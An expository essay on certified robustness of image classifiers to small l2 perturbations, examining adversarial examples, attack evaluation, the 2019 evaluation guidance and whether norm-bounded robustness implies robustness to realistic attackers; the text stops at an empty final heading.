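# Certified robustness to small l2 perturbations as a first step towards defending against stronger attacks

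## Adversarial examples, threat models and the measurement of robustness

Certified robustness is a provable guarantee that no change to a given input within a stated distance will alter a machine-learning model's output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, and much of it measures distance by the l2 norm, the straight-line length of a change. These distances are small, and real attackers need not stay within them. Researchers usually defend the work as a first step, arguing that a defence that fails against small changes will also fail against stronger attacks. They tend to cite *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) for this. Whether the argument holds depends on what "robust", "weaker" and "proved" mean, so this section defines those terms first.

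### One altered photograph

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) defines an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) published the best-known case in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They moved the numbers encoding it up or down by 0.007, which on GoogLeNet's scale is about one step of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The picture still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

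The trick lies in choosing which numbers go up and which go down. A classifier's loss is a number that grows as its answer gets worse, and the gradient of the loss tells the attacker, for each input number, which direction makes the loss grow. The attacker moves every number by the same small amount ε in its harmful direction:

$$\eta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

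Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label, $\theta$ the model's parameters, $J$ the loss and $\eta$ the change the attacker adds. Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method.

Such tiny steps can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a model computes a score by multiplying each of $n$ input numbers by a weight and adding up the results. If an attacker changes every input by $\varepsilon$, choosing the signs so that all the changes push the score the same way, the score shifts by $\varepsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of the weights. With 150,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and steps of 0.007, the shift is 10.5. Steps of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of about 0.03. Real networks are more complicated than one weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough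 for the same effect to occur.

Their experiments fit that account. A network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial digits they made for it. Training on digits with random noise barely helped, giving error rates of 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

Random testing is therefore a poor way to look for such failures, even though an attacker may be able to find them by calculation. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

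### Who the attacker is

A claim that a model is robust is incomplete without a threat model, which specifies the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that the model is supposed to withstand. Without these limits, the claim is either untestable or trivially false. An unrestricted attacker could corrupt the model's weights or replace the panda photograph with a picture of a gibbon.

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong answer, while in a targeted attack they want a particular one. In malware detection, usually only one direction of error matters, because an attacker gains by passing off a malicious program as harmless and has little use for the reverse.

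Attacks are divided mainly into white-box and black-box, according to what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the model completely, including its parameters, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker knows nothing about the model's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term gray-box for attacks that fall between these two, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

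An attacker with only black-box access can still fool a classifier. NIST reports recent methods that typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model and build adversarial examples against it, which often fool the real target too.

Researchers normally assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a convention they took from cryptography. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defence is called an adaptive attack. A model that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands every black-box attacker with the same goals and capabilities, because the white-box attacker can use any attack the black-box attacker can. A model that withstands every black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box attacker.

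A threat model specifies the attacker's capabilities, including how they may change an input. For images, researchers usually let the attacker alter any pixel but cap the total size of the alteration, assuming that a small enough change does not affect the true label. Other fields need other limits. For example, an attacker disguising malware may rewrite as much of the program as they like, provided that it still does its damage.

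### How large a change is

To cap the size of a change one needs a way to measure it, and the two usual measures disagree. Take a grey image of three pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the attacker alter two of them:

$$x = (0.50,\ 0.20,\ 0.80), \qquad x' = (0.53,\ 0.16,\ 0.80)$$

The change is $\delta = x' - x = (0.03,\ -0.04,\ 0)$. Its l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes:

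$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{0.03^2 + (-0.04)^2 + 0^2} = \sqrt{0.0025} = 0.05$$

Its l-infinity norm is the size of the largest change to any single value, ignoring the sign:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max(0.03,\ 0.04,\ 0) = 0.04$$

The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest norm of change that the attacker may use. The change above is exactly at the limit of both an l2 budget of 0.05 and an l-infinity budget of 0.04, but the two budgets describe different attackers because each permits changes that the other forbids. Brightening all three pixels by 0.04 stays within the l-infinity budget, but its l2 norm is about 0.069, which exceeds the l2 budget. Brightening only one pixel by 0.05 stays within the l2 budget but exceeds the l-infinity budget.

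The gap between the l2 and l-infinity norms of a change can grow with the size of the image. For an image of $d$ numbers, the l2 norm is between one and $\sqrt{d}$ times the l-infinity norm. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, so the maximum factor is about 388, and a change of 0.007 to every number has an l2 norm of about 2.7. Readers need both the norm and the scale of the pixel values to interpret a perturbation budget.

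### Robust accuracy as a worst case

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change the threat model allows. For a model $f$, a test set of $n$ images $x_i$ with true labels $y_i$, and an l2 budget ε, it is

$$\mathrm{RA}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ \min_{\|\delta\|_2 \le \varepsilon} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i + \delta) = y_i\big]$$

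The bracket equals 1 if the model gives the true label for the altered image and 0 otherwise. The minimum scores each image by its worst case, so a single change within the budget that causes a wrong label sets the image's score to 0. With a budget of zero, the formula gives clean accuracy. Robust accuracy cannot rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every change that a smaller one does.

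Nobody can test every perturbation available to an attacker. Even if the attacker can only raise or lower each of the 150,528 numbers in a 224-by-224 colour image by one brightness level, or leave it unchanged, there are $3^{150{,}528}$ combinations, a number with more than 71,000 digits.

Some methods are more efficient than brute force and can settle the question exactly for small networks. But Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that the exact problem is NP-complete for networks built from the common ReLU unit, which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. No one has an efficient method that solves every case of an NP-complete problem, so in practice researchers compute lower and upper bounds on robust accuracy.

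### The upper bound comes from attacks

An attack is a search for a permitted change that makes the model misclassify an image. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the gradient-sign step many times and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, moves back to the nearest point inside it. If an attack finds such a change, that change proves that the model is not robust on that image.

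If an attack finds no adversarial example for an image, the model may be robust there, or a better search might have found one. The share of images still classified correctly under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and stronger attacks lower it towards the true value, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*.

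The number of steps an attack needs varies widely from image to image. Against one undefended classifier, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three steps, but some images take thousands. PGD can also get stuck alternating between the same two points, in which case more steps won't help, even though a harmful change may exist elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

OpenAI describes a starker case of a failed attack, in which a classifier that reports probabilities is changed to report only its top label. Tiny changes to the input then usually leave the output exactly the same, so the gradient is zero and a gradient-based search has no direction to move in. The model looks much more robust when measured by that attack, but its robust accuracy is unchanged because it assigns the same label to every image as before.

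Robust accuracy measured with a weak attack can be an overestimate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained their digit network on adversarial examples, a method now called adversarial training, and its error rate on such examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, leaving it with 82.1% accuracy under attack. But they used the one-step gradient-sign method, which Carlini and colleagues write "was never intended to be a strong attack", so the true robust accuracy could have been far lower. NIST describes the field as having a history of defences that did well against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

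### The lower bound comes from certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within a given budget alters the model's output on a given input. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, contrasts this with a failed attack, which may have missed a change that would have worked. Randomized smoothing, one of several techniques that produce such proofs, classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote. Its guarantee holds with a stated high probability.

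A certificate guarantees that a model's prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong. If a model confidently labels an unaltered image of a panda "gibbon", a certificate shows only that the model will also label every nearby image "gibbon". Certified accuracy therefore counts an image only if the model classifies it correctly and the prediction is certified at the stated budget.

This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy, because methods of proof are usually cautious. They may fail to certify an image on which the model is in fact robust. (Usage varies a little: *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) applies "certified accuracy" to the exact share of correct and robust predictions, and uses certificates to estimate a lower bound on it.)

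*Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) explains that attacks give an upper bound on the fraction of inputs that are robust, since any input on which an attack succeeds is not robust, while verification gives a lower bound. For example, suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly. Under the best available attack, 60 remain correct, and 45 of those are also certified at the same budget. The model's robust accuracy on these images is then between 45% and 60% at that budget.

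| Images | What the tests found | Robust? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The model is wrong on the unaltered image | No |
| 30 | Correct at first, but the attack found a harmful change | No |
| 45 | Correct, with a certificate | Yes |
| 15 | Correct, the attack failed, no certificate | Unknown |

Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 60% and certified accuracy is 45%. Robust accuracy is therefore between 45% and 60%, depending on how many of the 15 images that the attack failed to break and the proof failed to certify are robust. A better attack might break some of these images and lower the upper bound, and a tighter proof might certify some and raise the lower bound, but neither would change the model. Without certification, the researchers would know only that robust accuracy was at most 60%.

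An attack and a certificate can be compared only if they use the same norm and the same budget. In that case, no attack can break an image with a valid certificate, so if one seems to succeed, there is a mistake in the proof or the code. Doldo and colleagues give this as a reason to run attacks even on models with proofs.

One attacker is stronger than another if it is allowed to do everything the other can and more, such as make larger changes in the same norm. A stronger attack, by contrast, is a better search for a harmful change by an attacker with the same permissions.

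## What the 2019 evaluation guidance claims

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidance because published defences for classifiers kept failing against better attacks, after first being reported to give high accuracy under attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 defences that three re-examinations, all co-written by Carlini, had found to be less robust than first reported.

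Some defence papers reported higher accuracy against the more powerful attacker, a warning sign that Gilmer and colleagues call hardness inversion. For example, if a defence seems to withstand white-box attackers better than black-box ones, the white-box attack's search has usually got stuck.

Nine researchers at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen published the guidance in February 2019. Most of it is practical, with a set of principles followed by a long checklist of mistakes that had spoiled earlier evaluations.

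Evaluations improved, but the defences still failed. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defence papers used adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from the main machine-learning conferences and got past every one using only well-known attack techniques. The designers of twelve defences accepted the result, and those of the thirteenth did not reply. Three of the paper's four authors had also co-written the 2019 guidance.

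One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, illustrates how an evaluation can mislead. It changes each layer of a network to pass on only its k largest values and set the rest to zero. The slightest change to an image can then alter which values survive, making the output jump. Plotted along a line of tiny changes, the loss looks like a row of flat steps at different heights. The gradient describes only the step the image is on, not the next one. The designers intended this, to deprive an attacker of a useful gradient.

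They tested the defence with gradient-based attacks of 20 to 40 steps and with adversarial examples built on a substitute model, but not with attacks that query the defended model itself. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, they reported 50.0% accuracy for an adversarially trained version when each colour value could change by at most eight brightness levels (an l-infinity budget of 8/255). Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around each image to smooth out jumps in the model's output, and accuracy fell to 0.16%. The model would have done better with adversarial training and without the new layers.

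### The comment on norm-bounded attackers

The passage relevant to small l2 budgets is a five-sentence paragraph in the guidance's discussion of what attackers can do. It concerns attackers whose changes must stay within a budget measured in an lp norm, such as l2 or l-infinity.

Carlini and colleagues begin by conceding that this threat model is "highly limited" and does not perfectly match real threats. In support, they cite the critique by Gilmer and colleagues and work on attackers who rotate or shift an image. Rotating or shifting an image can change it by a large amount in every lp norm while leaving it looking much the same.

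They also argue that the threat model is well defined, and that this helps researchers do principled work. Once someone has fixed a norm and a budget, robustness becomes a number that one could in principle compute, such as the worst loss an attacker can cause within the budget or the average size of the smallest change that makes the classifier err. Nobody can write down the set of all images that a person would still call a panda, so no comparable number exists for an attacker who may use any of them.

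The guidance then states that robustness to norm-bounded changes does not imply robustness to more realistic attackers, but that a lack of the first will "almost certainly" imply a lack of the second. Later authors rely on this second claim. Failing a norm-bounded test is therefore much more informative about real attackers than passing one. "Almost certainly" is a judgement. The guidance's paragraph gives no proof or experiment to support it, and the two works cited there support only the first claim.

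Carlini and colleagues conclude that working on robustness in these threat models is "a useful exercise".

The paragraph implies that a model robust to realistic attackers would almost certainly also be robust to small changes. This describes a finished model and leaves open what researchers should work on first. The paragraph doesn't specify a budget or a preferred norm, and it doesn't discuss certificates. The guidance never states that certifying robustness within a small l2 budget is a necessary step towards anything.

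In the guidance, the words "necessary but not sufficient" refer to non-adaptive attacks, which ignore how a defence works. Carlini and colleagues say that a defence has to withstand these attacks, but in the next sentence they describe testing against them as "of very limited utility". So they plainly did not think a test is worth much just because every good defence would pass it.

In 2017 Carlini and David Wagner tested some defences against an attacker who did not know that any defence was present, simply to show that the defences failed even then. Others gave this weak test more weight than the two had intended. The guidance says that they regret not making their purpose explicit, and it discourages other researchers from citing the work as support for that threat model.

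### What the guidance asks of a norm bound

The guidance gives three common reasons for studying defences. A researcher may want to protect a real system from attackers such as spammers. They may want to know how badly a system could fail in an unpredictable world, and use attacks to find rare failures that random tests miss. Or they may want to measure how far machine learning remains from human ability. Image classifiers rival people on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can often reduce their accuracy to random guessing, far below what the least informed person would score.

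The case for a small norm bound depends heavily on which of these reasons applies. That no real attacker would keep to the bound matters a great deal if the aim is to stop spammers. It hardly matters if the aim is to compare machines with people, because a model that changes its answer over an invisible difference still reveals a gap between the two. The checklist's requirements also depend on the aim. A defence justified by security should have a threat model that realistically represents some adversary, while one aimed at worst-case robustness should have a threat model that covers the variation the system could meet.

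Under another item, researchers should "think carefully and justify" any lp bound they place on the attacker. This item is in the group of severe flaws, which can invalidate a result entirely. Citing the guidance's own comment on norm-bounded attackers is not really enough, because the comment gives a reason to study such attackers in general but does not explain why the attacker in a particular application would stop at, say, an l2 norm of 0.5. For defences of image classifiers that are meant to be general, the checklist also recommends tests with rotations, shifts, common kinds of image corruption and increasing amounts of random noise.

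A norm bound helps most by making claims falsifiable. Carlini and colleagues treat this as a condition of doing science, meaning that some experiment must be able to contradict the claim. Their example is a defence that is supposed to withstand l2 changes of norm up to 1.5. A successful attack with a norm of 1.4 refutes that claim. An attack that changes no pixel by more than 0.1 but has an l2 norm above 1.5 does not break the defence, because its designers never promised protection against such an attack. It is still useful research, since it suggests that the defence may be of limited practical use. The robustness claim for k-Winners-Take-All specified a norm and a budget, so Tramèr and colleagues could clearly refute it.

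According to the 2019 guidance, provable approaches are preferable to purely heuristic ones. Brau and colleagues still drew the same lesson in 2026 from the record of failed defences. But the proofs available in 2019 mostly worked only for networks designed with the proof in mind. The best provable approaches could certify a small amount of robustness on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the best defences without proofs often seemed orders of magnitude more robust.

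Carlini and colleagues also point out that a certificate covers only the particular images that have been checked and proves nothing about new ones, which are the images users care about. In this respect certified networks fall short of provably correct cryptography. The checklist puts the advice to look into proofs among the items that apply only to some defences, which suggests that Carlini and colleagues did not consider certification a required first step.

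### Where the stronger claim comes from

The stronger position, that a defence should begin by certifying robustness within a small l2 budget, combines three claims: a secure model must withstand small changes, a proof is better than a test, and l2 is the norm to use. The guidance contains a hedged version of the first and a qualified version of the second.

The guidance does not contain the third. Carlini and colleagues suggest separate starting attacks for l1 (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), l2 and l-infinity, and say the right measure depends on the task. For inputs that are yes-or-no features, for instance, they suggest limiting how many the attacker may flip.

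The preference for l2 may come partly from Carlini and Wagner's earlier paper, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). They built attacks for three distance measures and used them to defeat a defence called defensive distillation. They advised future defenders to establish robustness in l2, because a defence that stops their l2 attack will also stop their other two. But this reasoning covers only those three attacks. Budgets in l2 and l-infinity each permit changes that the other forbids, so an l2 certificate does not generally guarantee robustness to l-infinity attacks.

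Gilmer and colleagues trace the focus on small changes in part to a 2013 paper by Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who searched for the change with the smallest l2 norm that would make a classifier err. A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy reasoned from the precision of sensors. An ordinary digital image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to change its answer over such a difference. This reasoning applies to each pixel value separately, so l-infinity is the natural norm. Their experiments on handwritten digits allowed much larger changes, up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. They justified this by noting that each pixel is essentially either ink or blank, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty.

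Gilmer and colleagues, including Goodfellow, wrote four years later that this had been intended in the 2014 paper as "a toy problem where evaluation would be easy", in the hope that a solution would generalise to other problems.

Robustness to small perturbations is easy to evaluate because the altered images can keep their original labels. Scoring a classifier on a new image requires knowing the right answer, and asking people is slow. But an image within a tiny distance of a labelled panda can also be labelled "panda", so researchers can generate and score as many altered images as they like. Farther from the labelled images, this stops working, and there is no good automatic way to check the classifier's answers.

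By 2018, Gilmer and colleagues thought the hope looked unfounded. The best solutions to the toy problem trained a model more or less directly on the norm-bounded score and did not seem to carry over to other threat models. Goodfellow defended the research in a footnote of his own. He argued that if work on small changes reveals something fundamental about deep networks, it is useful basic research and may later have implications for security.

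Researchers choose a toy problem because it is easy to score, and they can drop it if it teaches them nothing. They cannot drop a necessary condition, which is how later papers described small-norm robustness. *RobustBench* (2020), which introduced a public benchmark for comparing defences, calls robustness to small lp changes "necessary but not sufficient", without the guidance's "almost certainly". This remark covers lp norms in general and does not concern proofs, so it supports only the first of the three claims.

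### What two of the guidance's authors said later

Goodfellow (2019) returned to the subject a month after the guidance appeared. *A Research Agenda* describes an attacker who submits unaltered images until the model misclassifies one, then resubmits that one repeatedly. Against a CIFAR-10 classifier with a 2% error rate, the attacker needs about 50 attempts on average to find a mistake. Over 10,000 submissions, the model gets about 99.5% wrong.

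Certified defences do not stop this attack, because a certified model still makes some errors on ordinary images and repeats them reliably. Goodfellow wrote that such defences still help when a model's inputs differ from its training data, and that an eventual solution will have to deal with both problems. That is close to saying that robustness to altered inputs is one necessary part of security, though he did not tie it to a small perturbation budget or to l2.

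Carlini was blunter later, in slides for a talk, *2021 attacks that matter* (2021). He urged researchers to attack and defend real systems, and wrote that he did not care whether a defence was robust so long as people learned something new from it.

A year later, Carlini (2022), in *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, looked back at the 2016 paper that had recommended l2. He still found constrained attacks interesting, but thought the paper should have made clear that other measures matter too. He noted that in many security settings an attacker may make very large changes or invent a new input from scratch. Researchers work on constrained attacks because these are harder, and someone who can succeed at the harder task can succeed at the easier one. This is the guidance's inference applied to attackers. It gives people who design attacks a good reason to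 practise under tight limits, but it is less useful to a defender, since stopping an attacker who works under tight limits may leave the easier attacks open.

### Small-norm robustness as a minimal requirement

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) give the fullest defence of the stronger view in their position paper, *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* They call the norm-bounded threat model a "minimal requirement" for using models safely where security is critical. They cite the 2019 guidance for its examples of physical attacks, such as patterned glasses that fool face recognition, but argue for the requirement on other grounds.

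One argument from Mangal and colleagues does not depend on attackers. They say that a model lacks conceptual soundness if it relies on features that people would not accept as reasons. For example, a model might label a picture of a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in it. Tennis balls often appear with dogs, but no person would treat the ball as what makes something a dog. An adversarial change is an extreme case, since it means nothing to a person and yet determines the model's answer. A model with adversarial examples must therefore be relying on something it should not. I think this is the strongest part of their case, and it belongs with the guidance's third motive, the comparison with human ability.

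The 2019 guidance also calls lp robustness the bedrock for other kinds of robustness. Its main evidence is that researchers have reused methods from lp research. For example, the set of all rotations of an image does not fit inside any small lp budget, but researchers can bound the angle of rotation and apply the same mathematics to the angle instead of the pixels. This reuse is a good reason to expect lp research to be useful, but it does not show that a model must withstand small lp perturbations before it can be secure.

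Mangal and colleagues also doubt that "looks the same to a person" can be defined formally enough for a certificate to use. A second neural network could assess whether two images look alike, but an attacker might fool it and the classifier together, which would make the certificate worthless. An attacker can't fool an lp distance, although it is a crude measure of similarity.

One objection in the guidance is that certificates cover only the images someone has already checked. A deployed system can partly address this by running the check on each input as it arrives, and declining to answer or calling in a person when the check fails. If the check passes, the model's answer is the same as it would have been for the original input, provided any attacker stayed within the budget. That answer may still be wrong, and the check has to be fast enough to run on every input, which rules out many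 proof methods.

Mangal and colleagues acknowledge a difficulty with calling the requirement minimal. Critics say the norm-bounded threat model is too weak because real attackers can make larger changes. It is also too strong in one respect, because it lets the attacker set every number in the input exactly. Someone wearing patterned glasses in front of a camera cannot control the pixels that precisely. A model could fail the small-norm test because of a change this person cannot produce, and still recognise their face correctly whatever glasses they wear.

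## When failing a weak test implies failing a strong one

A model that fails on small changes may still withstand a real attacker, as the patterned glasses show. Failing the weak test logically implies failing the strong one only if the stronger attacker is allowed to do everything the weaker one is.

### The containment argument

For a test image $x_i$ with true label $y_i$, let $W(x_i)$ be the set of images that a weak attacker may submit in its place, and $S(x_i)$ the set open to a strong attacker. Containment means that $W(x_i) \subseteq S(x_i)$ for every test image. Robust accuracy scores each image by its worst case, and enlarging the set of options can't improve the worst case:

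$$\min_{x' \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big] \ \le \min_{x' \in W(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') = y_i\big]$$

If the weak attacker can get a panda labelled "gibbon", the strong attacker can submit the same altered image. Averaging over the test images gives $\mathrm{RA}_S \le \mathrm{RA}_W$. A model with 30% robust accuracy against the weak attacker therefore has at most 30% against the strong one, while a model with 90% against the weak attacker could have anything from 0% to 90% against the strong one.

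The best achievable accuracy can be the same against a weak attacker and a stronger one. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) compares l2 and l-infinity attackers with the same numerical budget. No coordinate of a perturbation is larger in magnitude than the perturbation's l2 norm, so the l-infinity attacker can use every perturbation the l2 attacker can, and a model's error rate against it is at least as high. For the classification problem studied there, the lowest achievable error rates against the two attackers are equal.

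The proof requires that both attackers start from the same images and that no permitted change alters the true label. A classifier that fails on slightly altered images of cats may still be reliable on road signs, so its score on cats doesn't show how well it would withstand an attacker who alters only signs.

Failing the weak test implies failing the strong one only if every success for the weak attacker also counts as a success for the strong one. Suppose a small change makes a model read a stop sign as a yield sign. That change is enough for an attacker who wants any wrong answer, but not for one who needs the model to read "speed limit", however large a change that attacker is allowed to make.

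Failing a weak test predicts successful strong attacks only if the strong attacker knows at least as much as the weak one. Robust accuracy depends on which harmful changes exist, whether or not anyone can find them, so a white-box test may turn up a change that an outsider would never discover. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a prohibited image, which gives them little chance to search.

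*AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) criticises researchers for judging attacks and defences by different standards. An attack can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across many models, datasets and attackers. Some of this asymmetry is logical, because a robustness claim covers every permitted change and a single harmful change refutes it. If the stronger attacker can make every change the weaker one can, that same change also refutes the corresponding claim about the stronger attacker.

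### Hardness inversion

Because an attack is an imperfect search, measured accuracies can violate the inequality even though true ones cannot, which is called hardness inversion. Besides the white-box case already mentioned, Gilmer and colleagues cite papers that report higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than targeted ones. An untargeted attacker accepts any wrong label, including the one a targeted attacker wants, so it should succeed at least as often.

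Even a competent untargeted attack sometimes does worse than a targeted attack run on each wrong label in turn. Carlini and colleagues note that many untargeted attacks work by lowering the model's confidence in the right answer, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in a particular wrong one.

Suppose an attack with an l2 budget of 0.5 breaks 60 of 100 images, and an attack with a budget of 1.0 breaks only 45. Robust accuracy at 1.0 is still at most 40%, not the 55% measured with the second attack, because the larger budget permits all the changes that broke the 60 images. If 10 of the 45 images are ones the smaller attack missed, the two attacks together break 70, and the bound falls to 30%. This is why the 2019 guidance recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack tried on it.

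Some of the guidance's other sanity checks also rely on one set of perturbations containing another. An attack should succeed more often as its budget grows, and with a large enough budget accuracy should fall to chance. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no classifier can do better than chance.

Passing these checks doesn't make an evaluation sound. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) re-tested a defence that had kept 32.32% accuracy under the original PGD attack. An improved version of PGD reduced that to 8.16%, and a different attack reduced it to 0.71%. The original attack could have shown accuracy falling steadily as the budget grew and still overestimated it at every budget.

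### Converting between l2 and l-infinity

Within one norm, a larger budget always contains a smaller one. With different norms, containment depends on the budgets and on the number of values in the image, $d$. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$*, give the general condition under which neither attacker contains the other. For l2 and l-infinity budgets $\varepsilon_2$ and $\varepsilon_\infty$ it is

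$$\varepsilon_\infty < \varepsilon_2 < \sqrt{d}\,\varepsilon_\infty$$

Below this range the l-infinity attacker can do everything the l2 attacker can, and above it the reverse is true. Common budgets fall well inside the range:

| Images | l-infinity budget | Largest l2 budget it contains | Smallest l2 budget that contains it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 |
| 224-by-224 colour (150,528 values) | 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 |

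On the larger image, with values scaled from 0 to 1, robustness at l-infinity 4/255 does not entail robustness at l2 0.5, even though the l-infinity attacker can reach a much larger l2 distance. That attacker can move every value by four steps on the 256-level brightness scale, which adds up to an l2 distance of 6.1. An l2 budget of 0.5, spread evenly, moves each value by only about 0.0013, a third of one step. But the l2 attacker can instead move one value by half its range, or 100 values by 0.05 each, and both exceed the l-infinity attacker's limit of 4/255 per value.

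A defender also cannot close the gap by raising the l-infinity budget until it contains the l2 one, because that would take a budget of 0.5, which is large enough to turn every image into the same grey square.

Researchers sometimes choose "equivalent" budgets by matching volumes, which does not ensure that one set of perturbations contains the other. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) uses the approximate conversion $\varepsilon_2 = \sqrt{d/\pi}\,\varepsilon_\infty$. For handwritten digits of 784 pixels, this pairs an l-infinity budget of 0.1 with an l2 budget of 1.58, but robustness at that l-infinity budget guarantees robustness only up to an l2 distance of 0.1.

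Two regions of equal volume may hardly overlap at all. Araujo, Meunier and colleagues (2020), in *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples*, prove that the shared fraction shrinks towards zero as the number of values grows. For a 224-by-224 colour image, the formula in their proof puts it below one part in $10^{640}$. (Their table lists a far smaller figure, which does not follow from the formula.)

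We can infer little from this about how a trained model will do, because attackers do not pick changes at random. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of roughly equal volume, Araujo and colleagues found that a model trained against l-infinity changes kept 43% accuracy under an l-infinity attack and 37% under an l2 attack, while an undefended model scored 0% on both. They describe the l2 robustness of l-infinity training as almost null, which seems too harsh given the 37%. They did find that the l2 attack adapts by concentrating the same budget on fewer values. Its largest change to any single value averaged 0.200 against the trained model, up from 0.075 against an undefended one, while its l2 size was 0.83 against both.

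When neither attacker contains the other, either may do better, and hardness inversion does not apply. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single $l_p$-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2021) tested ImageNet models trained at l-infinity 4/255. A ResNet-50 scored 29.8% against that attacker and 17.7% against an l2 attacker with a budget of 2. A small vision transformer scored 35.6% and 40.1%, the opposite order, and neither result suggests a faulty test.

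### Attackers outside the laboratory

The best realistic case for containment is an attacker who may edit an image freely as long as its content survives. Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past an automatic copyright detector. Viewers will tolerate cropping or a large border, and certainly noise too faint to see. This attacker can make any small l2 change, so a detector that fails the small-change test has a weakness the attacker could exploit with enough knowledge to find it.

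Even here, the file format can prevent an attack. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) lists two limits on real image attacks: pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, and the change must survive processing such as compression. The evenly spread change of 0.0013 fails because rounding each pixel value to the nearest whole number restores the original image exactly.

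Many other changes survive rounding. A budget of 0.5 is enough to change 16,256 values, about 11% of the image, by one full level each. A model that fails for some fractional change will often fail for a whole-number one too, but this is not guaranteed. Researchers can restore containment by rounding each adversarial example and counting only those that still fool the model.

Containment fails more seriously for stickers on a road sign. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, write the altered image as $x + M\delta$, where the mask $M$ is 1 under the stickers and 0 elsewhere. The attacker can change the covered pixels enormously but cannot touch the rest, whereas a small l2 budget permits faint changes anywhere. A classifier might therefore be fooled by a faint pattern across the whole picture and still read every stickered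 sign correctly. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020) calls whole-image changes unrealistic as a model of physical attacks for much the same reason.

Being able to affect the whole picture isn't enough either. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes an attack that puts a sticker with a few dots on the camera's lens. The dots can only add smooth blotches to the photograph, so the range of possible changes is much smaller than in a digital attack.

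With malware, the real attacks can be a subset of the attacks researchers test, rather than the reverse. A malware classifier usually reads a list of features extracted from a program, such as which permissions it requests. Researchers can change these features directly, but a malware author has to produce a program that has the new features and still works. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) describes attacks on malware classifiers as much harder to carry out for this reason. Adding one piece of code may also bring in other code it depends on, which changes features the attacker meant to leave alone.

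Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a working program can evade the classifier only if some permitted change to the features would also evade it. Such a change may exist even if no working program can produce it. An attacker who edits the features directly is therefore stronger than one who must produce a working program, and a classifier that fails against the stronger attacker may still stop every working program.

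A small l2 budget is particularly unsuited to this setting. DREBIN, the Android malware classifier that Pierazzi and colleagues attacked, records each feature as present (1) or absent (0). Adding a single feature is a change of l2 norm 1, so a failure within a budget of 0.5 involves an input that no program could produce.

### What "almost certainly" rests on

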